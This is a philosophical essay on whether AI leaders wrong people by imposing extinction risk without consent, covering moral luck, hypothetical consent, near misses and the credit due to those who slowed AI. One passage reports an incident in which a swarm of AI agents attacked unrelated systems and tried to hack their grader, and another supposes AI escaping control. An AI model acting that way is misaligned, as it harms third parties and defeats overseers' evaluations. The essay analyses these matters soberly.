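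The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the right that Thomson doubted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, though good enough reasons can override it. This view seems to explain the cases best. Smith and the surgeon's unwilling patient can both complain that someone risked their lives without permission, before anyone knew the result. If Hansson is right, a leader whose gamble succeeds has still wronged everyone alive, unless good enough reasons overrode their right.

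A leader might reply that a good outcome would show there had never been any risk. A grass snake has no venom, so it puts nobody in danger of poisoning, however frightened they are. Thomson judges what people ought to do by the actual facts, including facts they could not have known, so on her view the leader might have done nothing wrong if AI had been safe all along. Oberdiek more convincingly judges by the evidence that a reasonably careful person would have gathered. If a man points a gun that he thinks may be loaded at a stranger and pulls the trigger, he can't excuse himself by discovering that it was empty. Some AI leaders have likewise acknowledged a risk, putting the chance of disaster at 10% or more.

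### Why driving to work is different

A right not to be exposed to any risk would forbid almost everything. Nicholas Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that we may run someone over on the way to work or give someone the flu by talking to them. He concludes that endangering others can't be a decisive objection to building advanced AI. He adds that people who respond by arguing about the size of the risk have conceded that consequences decide the matter.

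That last step is a mistake, because the size of a risk can matter alongside consent and fairness. Similarly, a person can think that stealing someone's savings is worse than stealing a penny without thinking that only money matters.

Decker's main point is a real difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of paralysis. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two possible solutions. The first is that only risks above some threshold violate rights. Robert Nozick found this hard to accept, because stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, so it is unclear why a small risk should not. The second, which Hansson adopts, is that good reasons can override the right. Part of his account of which reasons are good enough is reciprocity. You and I may endanger each other by driving because the permission is mutual and the whole system of risks benefits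 each of us.

Traffic kills about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, so the average person has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of dying in it each year. A leader who adds 0.19 percentage points to the risk of extinction gives each person an extra 1 in 530 chance of dying, about 13 times the risk from a year of traffic. But that traffic involves more than a billion drivers, so the average driver causes roughly one death per thousand years of driving, whereas the leader alone causes 15.5 million expected deaths. Most car journeys save nobody, though, while the leader may also save up to 15.5 million people.

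The benefits of driving are widely shared, but Amish farmers who reject cars still face some danger from them. Oberdiek replies that even they benefit from other activities that are about as risky as driving, so they could not reasonably reject a rule that permits all such activities. Simons suspects that this reply relies on adding up benefits across different people, which Oberdiek wanted to avoid. Even if the reply works for cars, it doesn't work for AI, because there is no familiar group of useful activities that each carry a noticeable chance of killing everyone.

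By Oberdiek's own test, a risk is permissible if no one could reasonably reject the principle behind it, given what they personally stand to gain and lose. The 20-year-old in the table could reject a principle that allowed this haste. The 85-year-old could also object to delay, which is the best argument for speed under this test. But a demand not to be endangered, like the 20-year-old's, is usually stronger than a demand to be rescued, like the 85-year-old's.

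Driving is also reciprocal in a way that AI is not. Almost any adult can learn to drive, but only a few people can add to the risk of human extinction by deciding to train a larger model. Rival AI leaders endanger one another, so they might claim a fair exchange among themselves, but a farmer in Kenya has no comparable risk to impose on them.

Finally, drivers follow public rules. Thomson thinks the man with the log acts wrongly mainly because the law forbids dumping on the highway. If his town had set aside a little-used stretch of road for residents' debris, he could have thrown the log there without doing anything wrong, even if his neighbour still chose to walk there. No law forbade OpenAI to train GPT-3, but no legislature had weighed the danger and decided to allow it, as the town would have decided to allow dumping.

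Rules can also require drivers to carry insurance. Endörfer, who writes on the ethics of risk, argues that compensating victims is likely to be a very important part of what makes useful but dangerous activities acceptable. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, so any compensation for that risk would have to come in advance, perhaps as a guaranteed share of AI's benefits.

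### Who could give permission

AI leaders could not have obtained everyone's consent. If every person had a veto, one resident could stop all driving in a town, and one person anywhere could stop AI. The philosopher David McCarthy notes that we may impose some risks on people without their consent, but others only with it. If the risk of extinction is too great to impose without consent, but unanimous consent is impossible, something else has to replace unanimous consent.

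Decker appeals to **hypothetical consent**. He believes that everyone now alive would accept an offer of immortality in exchange for some risk of death. Olle Häggström believes the opposite. Both are guesses, and the offer Decker imagines is also much better than the one most leaders could make. A leader who brings AI forward by three months offers people the same AI slightly sooner, perhaps with a higher chance of catastrophe.

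Contract theories of ethics use a more careful kind of hypothetical consent, in which people choose rules for a society without knowing who they will be in it. John Harsanyi thought they would choose whatever gave the best average result, while John Rawls thought they would protect whoever ended up worst off. This method does not settle whether to take the gamble, because the result depends on how cautious we imagine these people to be.

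Doctors rely on what a patient would have wanted mainly when the patient is unconscious. The public can answer, so a leader who assumes its consent needs to explain why they did not ask for it.

**A vote** would at least use people's actual opinions. But 51% of people can't consent for the other 49%, and with AI, voters might split by age. If older voters chose speed because they had the most to gain, younger people would bear a risk they had voted against. A fair vote would need some protection for the people who were outvoted, such as a strict upper limit on the risk.

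**Legislation and licensing** seem more practical. A legislature can hear evidence, set a limit on risk and let a regulator refuse permission before a company takes the dangerous step. The decision then belongs to people who do not profit directly from saying yes. The permission would still be incomplete, because the US Congress represents only about 4% of the people an American company could endanger. An international agreement would cover many more of them, though some of the governments that signed it would not have been chosen by their citizens.

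None of these procedures existed for advanced AI in 2015. Their absence partly excuses a founder who acted without permission, but not a leader who later resisted creating them.

### What the public has said

The clearest public demand for permission is the Statement on Superintelligence, published on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that this will be done safely and under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". More than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities had signed at the launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later put the number above 50,000. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

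The Statement requires public support as well as safety, so even a superintelligence that scientists agreed was safe would have to wait for the public to accept it. The Statement does not specify how to measure that support, or in which countries.

The institute also released a poll of Americans, summarised in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). In the poll, 73% wanted robust regulation of AI, and 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current situation, which a comment on *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) describes as "fast, unregulated development".

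The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 5% figure does not establish that. Some of the other 95% may be undecided, and some may want fast development under strict rules, so they would not choose "fast, unregulated". The poll also came from an organisation campaigning for a ban, and covered one country.

Still, 64% is a large majority, and awkward wording alone probably does not explain it. The result is evidence against Decker's guess, but it is not conclusive because the reported questions do not offer people immortality. It is stronger evidence that leaders lacked the American public's permission in 2025 than that they lacked it in 2015, when few people had thought about the question.

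### A critic who joined Anthropic

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) accepts most of the case against private companies taking this risk and explains why he was about to join one anyway. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, mostly researching the dangers of advanced AI. Anthropic had hired him to help design the character of its AI model, Claude.

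Carlsmith thinks AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic might play an important part in that. He writes that no private company should have the power to expose everyone alive to such a danger, and that in an ideal world no single government would have that power either.

He also thinks medical and economic benefits do not currently justify building superintelligence. He believes this is probably true even for selfish people, because they would do better to wait at least a few years while safety research improves. That is more plausible for the young than for the old.

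Carlsmith thinks the only workable justification for building superintelligence is that someone else will build it otherwise. He would prefer an enforced agreement that nobody builds it until people understand how to do so safely. Without one, he does not think Anthropic should simply shut down. If every company reasoned alike, each could stop and expect the others to stop too, but he thinks some would continue regardless. He believes Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be.

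One reader replied that the post reads like a complete argument for not working at Anthropic, and that Carlsmith could campaign for an international treaty instead. Carlsmith answers that an AI company can also help bring about restraint, for example by publishing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. But he is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing such things at a crippling cost to its business, which is when they would matter most.

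His position is consistent, because a person can think that nobody should have a certain power while trying to make its present holders use it better. And if a company really does lower everyone's total risk compared with what it would be without the company, the people it endangers have much less reason to complain. But this defence depends on the company actually lowering that risk, and the company is a poor judge of whether it does.

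Carlsmith is also joining as an employee to work on Claude's behaviour, which is different from deciding how fast to build. The people who decide that can't defend themselves merely by agreeing with him that they shouldn't have that power. They would also need to support rules that took it away from them, even when those rules cost their companies money.

### Being grateful and still objecting

Suppose your neighbour secretly takes your savings, bets them on a company he believes in, doubles them and gives you all the money. You might be delighted, and even touched that he kept nothing for himself. You could still tell him never to do it again, because the profit would not give him the right to bet your savings.

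A leader who sped up AI without permission could likewise deserve both blame for risking other people's lives and thanks for the skill, effort and goodwill that helped produce the benefit. Neither need reduce the other. The leader would deserve more blame if they hid the danger or fought regulation, and less if they told the public plainly about it and asked for rules.

If speeding up AI turns out well, people might forgive the gamble afterwards. That would be a weak kind of consent, because after a catastrophe nobody would be left to refuse it. Each person could also forgive only the risk to themselves. An 85-year-old saved by an early cure might do so gladly, while a 20-year-old who would have been alive anyway could reasonably say that someone should have asked first.

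## Should a good result change the verdict on the person who took the risk?

Imagine two AI leaders, Marta and Helen, who live in separate worlds. They have the same evidence, motives and safeguards. Each speeds up AI in a way that, as far as anyone can tell, has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. In Marta's world, AI goes well, and doctors use it to cure most diseases. In Helen's world, AI escapes human control and kills billions of people.

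Most people would thank Marta and condemn Helen, although both did the same thing. If Helen deserves more blame, she has had bad moral luck, because something outside her control has changed what she deserves.

### The reckless driver and the painter

The modern debate about moral luck began in 1976, when the philosophers Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams each published a paper questioning Immanuel Kant's view that luck can neither improve nor spoil a person's moral standing. Behind Kant's view is the idea that we can judge people morally only for what depends on factors under their control, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the Control Principle. It explains why you stop blaming a woman for stepping on your toes once you learn that somebody pushed her.

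Nagel, in *Moral Luck*, points out how often people ignore this principle. A drunk driver swerves on to the pavement. If nobody is there, he has committed a fairly minor offence, but if he kills someone he may go to prison for manslaughter. His recklessness is the same in both cases, and he has no control over whether anyone is there.

Nagel thinks the result's effect on our verdict is more than a surge of emotion after the event, because we can tell how the verdict depends on the result before we know the result. If you leave a baby alone in a running bath, you know as you race back upstairs that you have done something awful if the baby has drowned, and have merely been careless if it hasn't.

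Nagel describes four kinds of luck. One is resultant luck, or luck in how an action turns out. Another is luck in the situations people face. For example, a concentration camp officer might have led a harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. The other two are luck in one's character and in the earlier causes that shape one's choices. All four kinds affect AI leaders. Someone as ambitious as Sam Altman but born in 1900 would never have had the chance to endanger or improve the world with AI.

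Good luck makes the verdict milder in Nagel's examples of carelessness, but in his examples of political gambles it can turn blame into praise. The Decembrists, who persuaded the troops under their command to revolt against the tsar in 1825, would be heroes if they had won. They lost, and Nagel holds them partly responsible for the terrible punishments their troops suffered.

It therefore matters whether speeding up AI is more like drunk driving or more like starting a revolution. Like the revolutionaries, an AI leader may have a serious public aim and no safe alternative. But Nagel makes an exception for acts "so risky, that no results can make them all right". He doesn't say how much risk is too much, but knowingly adding a substantial chance of human extinction seems likely to qualify if any act does.

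Williams's best-known example is a partly fictional version of the painter Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint in Tahiti without knowing whether he has the talent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, Williams held that "the only thing that will justify his choice will be success itself". But the success or failure has to come from the project. If Gauguin had injured his hand on the voyage and never painted again, his choice would have failed, but that wouldn't have shown it was a mistake. If he had painted for years and the pictures were bad, that would have shown he was wrong to go.

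The same distinction applies to good luck. Suppose an AI leader bets that careful work will keep powerful AI under control. If the world avoids an AI catastrophe only because a war destroys the chip factories before anyone can build a dangerous system, the leader's project has not succeeded.

Gauguin is still a poor model for an AI leader. Williams was mainly asking what could justify Gauguin in his own eyes, and he accepted that the family Gauguin abandoned might have a fair complaint even if he painted a masterpiece. He also did not think that success excuses people who gamble with what belongs to others, such as a trustee who puts children's money into a risky investment.

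### The case that results never change desert

In *The Case Against Moral Luck*, David Enoch and Andrei Marmor describe two men, Arnold and Brian, who drive home drunk from a party and run a red light. Arnold meets nobody, while Brian kills a pedestrian. Enoch and Marmor say the two are equally to blame, because blame depends only on what each man could have foreseen before he set off.

They accept that what happened in Brian's case was worse. But an earthquake that kills many people is also worse than one that kills few, and nobody draws a moral conclusion about the earthquake. They then suppose that Brian's victim was about to discover a cure for AIDS that could have saved millions. Hardly anyone would hold Brian morally responsible for millions of deaths, even though he prevented the cure. So causing a terrible result is not enough to make someone blameworthy for it.

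Enoch and Marmor also separate how much blame people deserve from how others should treat them. A court may have good reasons, such as deterrence, to punish Brian more severely than Arnold, and Brian ought to feel a kind of regret that Arnold need not. The same applies to rewards. An investor who makes a sound decision and loses her money deserves no criticism, but nobody owes her the money back. Likewise, Marta might be entitled to keep the fortune her company earned without deserving more praise than Helen for the decision that earned it.

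In Enoch and Marmor's purest example, a hundred people will die unless you pull the right one of two handles. You can pull only one, and you have no idea which is right. You guess wrong, and they die. Enoch and Marmor think it would be irrational to reproach yourself, since you did the only sensible thing. It seems to follow that someone who guessed right would deserve praise for trying to help, but no more than you would. AI leaders usually had more options, such as gathering more evidence first, and a leader who neglected them is open to criticism even if the guess turned out well.

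The philosopher Michael Zimmerman reaches the same verdict by distinguishing the scope of responsibility from its degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks a gunman who kills his target is responsible for more things than one who misses, but is not *more responsible*. On this view, Marta is responsible for many cures and Helen for many deaths, but neither deserves a harsher judgement than the other.

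Zimmerman thinks that if luck in results doesn't affect blame, luck in circumstances shouldn't either, so a man who would have collaborated with the Nazis is as blameworthy as one who did. By the same reasoning, everyone who would have raced to build AI, given the money and the talent, is as much to blame as the people who did, and that could be a great many people.

Nathan Hanna objects with the case of Jimmy, who has promised his spouse not to eat at the local McDonald's. Jimmy knows he would give in if he drove past, so he takes another route. He is surely less to blame than if he had driven past and broken his promise. Likewise, an engineer who avoids AI companies because she knows she would get caught up in the race is less to blame than if she had joined one and raced.

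### The case that they do

The legal philosopher Michael Moore points out that we resent a murderer more than someone who tried to kill and failed, and that we feel guiltier when we have caused harm. He thinks the best explanation is that causing harm makes a person more blameworthy. These feelings are weak evidence by themselves, because knowing that a decision ended badly can also distort our view of how careful it was.

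Moore also questions whether these cases involve luck at all. If a gunman takes careful aim and hits his target, we wouldn't normally call that luck, even though he couldn't control the wind. In the ordinary sense, only a freak result is luck. By that standard, Helen's disaster wasn't luck, because she knew it had a one-in-ten chance of happening. Marta's success wasn't luck either, but it still doesn't show that a 10% risk was acceptable.

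In *Accepting Moral Luck*, Robert Hartman tries not to rely on such feelings. He imagines three assassins who have made the same careful plans. Sneezy has a sneezing fit at the last moment and can't shoot. Off-Target shoots, but the bullet hits a bird. Bullseye kills her victim. Many philosophers who think results don't affect blame still blame Off-Target more than Sneezy, because Off-Target fired. But Sneezy would have fired too if not for her allergies. Hartman argues that if an allergy can affect how much blame someone deserves, a bird probably can too, so Bullseye is more to blame than Off-Target.

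The obvious reply is that Off-Target and Bullseye did exactly the same thing, and Sneezy didn't do it. Hartman says that this reply assumes the point in dispute, but that seems too quick. Off-Target and Bullseye both made the final decision to fire and had nothing left to decide, whereas Sneezy never made that decision. If people deserve blame for their decisions, luck that prevents a decision matters in a way that later luck does not.

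In another paper, Hartman argues that rejecting only luck in results is an unstable position. If fairness rules out that kind of luck, he thinks, it also rules out luck in circumstances and character, which would leave nobody responsible for anything. This is a real difficulty, but even if we can't avoid some luck when we judge people, that is not a reason to allow more of it.

Michael Otsuka has a more limited view that fits AI leaders well. He holds that bad luck can add to people's blame only if they could have avoided all blame. A careful driver who hits a dog is blameless, but a reckless driver who hits one is more to blame than a reckless driver who doesn't, because he chose to drive recklessly. If speeding up AI was reckless, Helen would be more to blame than Marta, because Helen could have chosen not to take the risk. Marta would still deserve some blame for taking it, and no praise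 for the good result.

The two sides partly agree. Hartman borrows the philosopher John Greco's distinction between people's moral record, which includes the results of their actions, and how good they are as people, which depends on what they freely do and would freely do in other situations. Marta and Helen are equally good by the second standard. Enoch and Marmor accept that we may have good reasons to treat the two women differently. The two sides mainly disagree about whether Helen *deserves* the worse treatment.

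### What each leader has to answer for

Williams also described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Most people would think badly of this driver if he dismissed the death as bad luck. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that the driver has to answer for the death even though he is not to blame. The parents may demand that he explain what happened, show that he took care and acknowledge his part in it. He owes them this because he caused a kind of harm that every driver has a duty to guard against. If he was careful, a short answer may be enough.

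Maximilian Kiener applies this idea to AI. When a self-driving vehicle kills someone, many philosophers worry that nobody is responsible, because nobody could fully control or foresee what the software would do. Kiener thinks many people are responsible, possibly including the engineers, the testers and the designers of the controls.

By this standard, Helen would owe the survivors a full account. She couldn't avoid this by saying that the AI was unpredictable or that thousands of other people helped build it. A driver who took every precaution can say he did his best, but that is a poor answer from someone who knowingly took a 10% risk of catastrophe. Marta has caused no such harm, so Kiener's test does not apply to her. But if it is wrong to expose people to a serious risk without their permission, she owes an explanation too, even if few people in her world think to ask for one.

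This explains the difference between the two women better than the idea that they deserve different things for their decision. Helen has far more to answer for, and people would rightly treat her differently, but she chose no worse than Marta. Marta therefore can't point to the cures as proof that she chose well.

### Is building AI like rolling dice?

Marta and Helen differ only in luck, but real AI leaders may also differ in skill. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei argues that the risk from building AI depends on what builders and governments do. He rejects the idea that it is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Builders can test their systems, add safeguards against misuse, train models carefully, study what happens inside them, and hold a model back when something looks wrong. They can also use well-built AI to defend against AI that someone else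 built carelessly. He thinks the right choices could make the risks very small, though never zero.

If he is right, a good outcome is partly an achievement. But the same argument makes a bad outcome harder to excuse, because a leader who could have reduced the risk and didn't can't blame bad luck. It also means that lawmakers and regulators would deserve some of the credit for a good outcome.

Part of the risk is still outside anyone's control. Very powerful AI may be easy or hard to control, and no builder decides which. Suppose the two are equally likely, and that the risk of catastrophe is as follows:

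| | If AI is easy to control | If AI is hard to control | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful leader | 1% | 30% | 15.5% |
| Careless leader | 5% | 60% | 32.5% |

The careful leader cuts the overall risk by 17 percentage points, or about half, and she deserves credit for that whatever happens. But the careless leader still has a 67.5% chance of success. Suppose we know only that AI went well under a leader we had thought equally likely to be careful or careless. The chance that she was careful is then 0.845 / (0.845 + 0.675), or about 56%, so the good outcome is only weak evidence that she was careful.

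How she worked would be better evidence. The most convincing evidence would be a written prediction of some danger, a safeguard against it, and records of the safeguard stopping it. It would also help if researchers had switched the safeguard off in a controlled test and seen the problem return, or if rivals without the safeguard had run into the same problem. A large safety budget is much weaker evidence, since a company can spend heavily on research that achieves little. The outside evaluators Anthropic has begun working with could supply stronger evidence than the company's own word, if they are free to publish what they find.

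A leader also needs to be good at judging how large the risk is. In *Moral Responsibility and "Moral Luck"* (1995), Brian Rosebury argues that our obligations to other people require us to assess the circumstances and probabilities and allow for our own fallibility, as well as care about their welfare. One of his examples is a civilised politician whose wishful thinking leads him to appease an aggressor. An AI leader who believed the risk was 5% because she badly wanted to build AI would have failed in this duty, even if the risk really was 5%.

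### What survival would show

Results can matter as evidence even if they don't change what anyone deserves. We rarely know exactly how careful a driver was, and a crash suggests he was careless. Some philosophers think this explains why it seems natural to blame the unlucky driver more. Enoch and Marmor agree that a crash is evidence, but point out that other evidence can outweigh it. If a camera showed that Arnold had been driving much faster than Brian, Arnold would be more to blame, even though only Brian killed someone.

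A single success is weak evidence that a gamble was safe. Suppose that the risk of an AI catastrophe is either 5% or 50%, and that we have no reason to favour either figure. Then AI goes well. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, the chance that the true risk was 5% is now:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50) ≈ 66%

That leaves about a one-in-three chance that the leader took a 50% risk of global catastrophe. We would need five such successes in a row to be more than 95% sure that the risk was 5%, but humanity will build its first superintelligence only once.

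Survival is even weaker evidence about the smaller differences in risk estimates that often divide experts. If the risk was equally likely to be 5% or 10%, a good outcome raises the probability that it was 5% from 50% to about 51%.

A good outcome is almost no evidence of how much danger a leader *added* by hurrying. Suppose the risk would otherwise have been 10%, and haste raised it to either 10.1% or 11%. If the two were equally likely beforehand, a good outcome raises the probability of the lower figure from 50% to only 50.3%. Yet three months of haste would be justified if it added 0.1 percentage points of risk and unjustified if it added a full point, because the break-even increase is about 0.19 points.

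Another complication is that nobody would be left after human extinction to observe that AI had gone badly. If a thousand planets took the same gamble, about 950 would survive if the risk of extinction were 5%, and about 500 if it were 50%. In both cases, historians on every surviving planet would see that AI didn't kill everyone.

On one view, the historians learn nothing about the risk from their survival, because they would have seen the same thing whatever the risk was. The chance that the risk was 5% then stays at 50%. On another view, a historian who finds herself alive should think a low risk more likely, because a low risk leaves more planets with historians on them. The chance that the risk was 5% is then 950 / (950 + 500), or 66% again.

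The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad supports the second view. If fifty marksmen fire at you and all miss, you should suspect that they missed on purpose, even though you wouldn't be alive to wonder about it if they had hit you. This is most convincing for people who were alive before the gamble and could have died in it. It is less clear what people born long afterwards should conclude. But the answer is 50% on one view and 66% on the other, so survival is weak evidence either way. The problem also arises only for extinction, because people could live to see AI take permanent control.

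### Near misses

Near misses can reveal much more, because people are alive afterwards to study them. Suppose that, if humanity survives, there is a 10% chance of a serious near miss along the way when the true risk is 5%, and an 80% chance when it is 50%. Starting again from equal odds:

| What we observe | Chance that the true risk was 5% |
|---|---|
| AI goes well, and we know nothing else | 66% |
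| AI goes well without a near miss | 90% |
| AI goes well after a near miss | 19% |

The exact figures depend on probabilities I made up, but the pattern holds whenever near misses are much more common in dangerous worlds. It also holds if survival itself is not evidence of safety, though the last two figures then become 82% and 11%. But a clean record is reassuring only if someone looked for near misses, because a company that never investigates its incidents will have none to report, however dangerous its work.

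In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo on Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Nielsen, its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons, but it produced 15. The bomb contained two forms of lithium, and the designers had believed that one of them, lithium-7, would not contribute to the explosion. Instead it turned into tritium, which made the explosion far bigger. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation and caused many deaths, though the number is disputed.

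Castle Bravo was a disaster for those people and a near miss only for the rest of humanity. In 1946 physicists had seriously investigated whether a hydrogen bomb might ignite the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth, and had correctly concluded that it would not. Nielsen is glad that scientists got that calculation right and the one about lithium wrong, rather than the other way round.

The lithium mistake shows that outstanding scientists could overlook a deadly reaction in a device they had designed, which nobody could have learned from humanity's survival alone. That was a good reason to check their other assurances more carefully. It does not show that the atmosphere calculation was a lucky guess, since a calculation with a wide enough safety margin can still reach the right conclusion despite an error of that size.

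The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident of 2026 is closer to this question. Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. In Amodei's account, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to do. They also tried to hack into the system that was grading their work, and individual agents sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

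Amodei thinks a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could have caused catastrophic damage. If so, the main thing that protected people was the agents' limited ability, which AI companies are working hard to increase. That makes the lack of harm look more like luck than skill. A safeguard that stopped the agents at their first attempt to break the rules would have been much more reassuring.

Amodei runs a competitor of OpenAI, so he has some reason to emphasise its failures. But he says similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it. A leader who kept developing AI at full speed after the incident would have less excuse than one who made the same choice a year earlier, even if both choices turned out well.

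### Fleming's luck and AI leaders' motives

Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 through a run of luck. A rare mould landed on a plate of bacteria in his laboratory. He happened to leave the plate on his bench, rather than in an incubator, when he went on holiday. The weather was first cold and then warm, which let the mould grow before the bacteria covered the plate. When Fleming returned, he saw nothing interesting and threw the plate away, but it escaped the disinfectant. He noticed something strange about the bacteria only when he picked the plate up again to show a visiting colleague.

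Fleming shared the 1945 Nobel Prize with Howard Florey and Ernst Chain, whose team had shown, about ten years after he discovered penicillin, that it could work as a medicine. Fleming told a colleague that he didn't deserve the prize. In one sense he was right, because an equally skilled scientist whose plates stayed free of mould would deserve just as much credit for skill. But the prize is for benefiting humanity, and giving it to people who do so encourages others to try. So it could be fair to give Fleming the prize without thinking him any better than the less lucky scientist.

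People could defend honours for a lucky AI leader in the same way, but Fleming's work put nobody in danger. If the mould had never landed on his plate, people would have waited longer for penicillin, whereas an AI leader's bad luck could kill everyone. Honouring an AI leader who survived a reckless gamble could also encourage others to take similar risks, while a prize for Fleming encourages people to look closely at their experiments.

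Even someone who does good skilfully may earn little moral credit if they do it for the wrong reasons. Kant's example was a shopkeeper who treats customers honestly only because it is good for business. The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits use the term "moral worth" for the credit a person earns for doing the right thing. Roughly, they hold that a right action has moral worth when the person does it for the reasons that make it right.

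Arpaly uses the example of Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes this is stealing. She thinks Huck deserves credit because he responds to Jim as a fellow human being. So people's own judgment of whether they acted well does not settle how much credit they deserve.

If speeding up AI was right because it saved lives, a leader earns moral credit for it to the extent that she did it to save lives. A leader who hurried to get rich or gain power earns none, even if she saved just as many people. Someone who sped up AI by accident, as Eliezer Yudkowsky may have done by warning about it, would earn no moral credit for the speed but could earn some for trying to prevent a disaster.

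Motives also affect blame for the risk. It seems worse to endanger people for money than in the hope of curing them, even if the danger is the same. But good motives can't make a reckless gamble acceptable, just as wanting to visit his mother doesn't entitle a drunk man to drive.

Amodei writes that he began as a biologist, hoping to find better treatments for diseases that had affected his family and himself. He joined AI in 2014 because he had come to think it would eventually be the most effective way to speed up that work. By 2016 he was also working on AI's risks, and he says he was haunted by the question of whether to work in the field at all. If this is accurate, he had the right kind of reasons. But a person can sincerely want to cure diseases and also want to win, and he wrote this account in 2026, as the head of a company that sells AI.

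Most people have mixed motives, so the best evidence of what a leader mainly wanted is what she did when her motives conflicted. For instance, she might have delayed a profitable product because of a safety problem, or published a result that embarrassed her own company. How she felt about her rivals' successes is also evidence, because a leader who mainly wanted the cures would be almost as happy if a competitor found them first, unless she had good reason to think the competitor was more dangerous.

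## What credit is due to those who slowed AI down or refused to take part?

If AI goes well, people who tried to slow it down or refused to help build it may look needlessly cautious, because nobody will be able to point to a disaster they prevented.

Suppose people slow AI down and so cut the risk that it kills everyone from 10% to 8%, saving an expected 166 million lives. If AI then goes well, the chance that their caution made the difference is only 2/92, or about 2%, because AI had a 92% chance of going well with the caution and a 90% chance without it. A critic who says that AI would have gone well anyway is almost certainly right, but that doesn't make the caution a mistake, just as a journey without a crash doesn't make it foolish to have worn a seat belt. Researchers can show that seat belts work by comparing thousands of crashes, but they have no comparable set of cases for the arrival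 of superintelligence.

### Frances Kelsey and the medicines that came late

In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in Europe. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist who had just joined the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. She thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept asking for more, although the company pressed her to approve the drug. In late 1961 doctors in West Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. In 1962 President Kennedy gave Kelsey one of the highest honours for a federal employee.

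People could see what Kelsey had achieved because other countries had approved the drug. An AI catastrophe would affect every country, so people could not learn what caution had prevented by looking at a less cautious country.

Kelsey held the drug back because the company's data were weak, and she later saw a report that it could damage nerves, but she had not predicted the birth defects. A reviewer who was just as careful about a drug that turned out to be harmless would have shown equally good judgement, but people would probably remember her, if at all, as obstructive. If AI goes well, the people who slowed it down will be in that reviewer's position.

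Drug regulators face the opposite complaint, that they seldom get the blame when a good medicine comes late. Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, said in 1974 that he could not find a single case of Congress investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings about drugs it had approved were too frequent to count. Parents can find out that a bad drug injured their child, but when someone dies while a good drug awaits approval, the family will usually blame the disease.

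Regulators get blamed for delay when patients know what they are waiting for. In 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. In 2005 Susan Wood, an FDA official, resigned in protest at the agency's delays in approving over-the-counter sales of the morning-after pill.

Nobody now knows which cures a slower pace of AI might be delaying. But if AI goes well and produces those cures, people will be able to count everyone who died of each disease in the months before its cure arrived. They still won't be able to see what good the caution did. So they may judge those who slowed AI down too harshly, even though people tend to judge slow drug regulators too leniently.

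Slowing AI down can still be a mistake. A three-month delay could result in up to 15.5 million deaths, so it would have to reduce extinction risk by about 0.19 percentage points to be worthwhile. Someone who delays AI without making it safer may have caused many deaths for no benefit, however good their intentions were.

### Refusing to join

Most people who refuse to work on AI have no visible effect on it. If a company fills the job with somebody just as good, the refusal doesn't delay AI. A refusal matters more if the person is hard to replace. Michael Nielsen declined any further involvement with OpenAI after attending its founding meeting, and the company may have missed some good ideas as a result, though nobody can say which ones.

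Credit for refusing also depends on whether the person had a real opportunity and why they turned it down. A programmer shows restraint if she turns down a fortune from an AI company because she thinks the work is too dangerous, but not if she rejects the company because she dislikes San Francisco.

### Resigning

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, in early 1944. He feared that Nazi Germany would build a bomb first, and thought only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using it. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up their bomb programme, so he left. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why, and let them think he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. The project tested its first bomb in July 1945, apparently no later than it would have with his help.

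Rotblat's departure didn't delay the bomb, and because he kept quiet about his reasons, it set no example at the time. But it is good evidence that he was sincere about why he joined, since he left when that reason no longer applied. Many of his colleagues had joined for the same reason and stayed.

Rotblat achieved much more after resigning from the Manhattan Project. He used Japanese measurements of the fallout from Castle Bravo to work out that the bomb was far dirtier than the American government had revealed. He also helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation. Some physicists who had stayed on the project, such as Victor Weisskopf, took part in Pugwash too, so Rotblat could probably have done much of this work without resigning.

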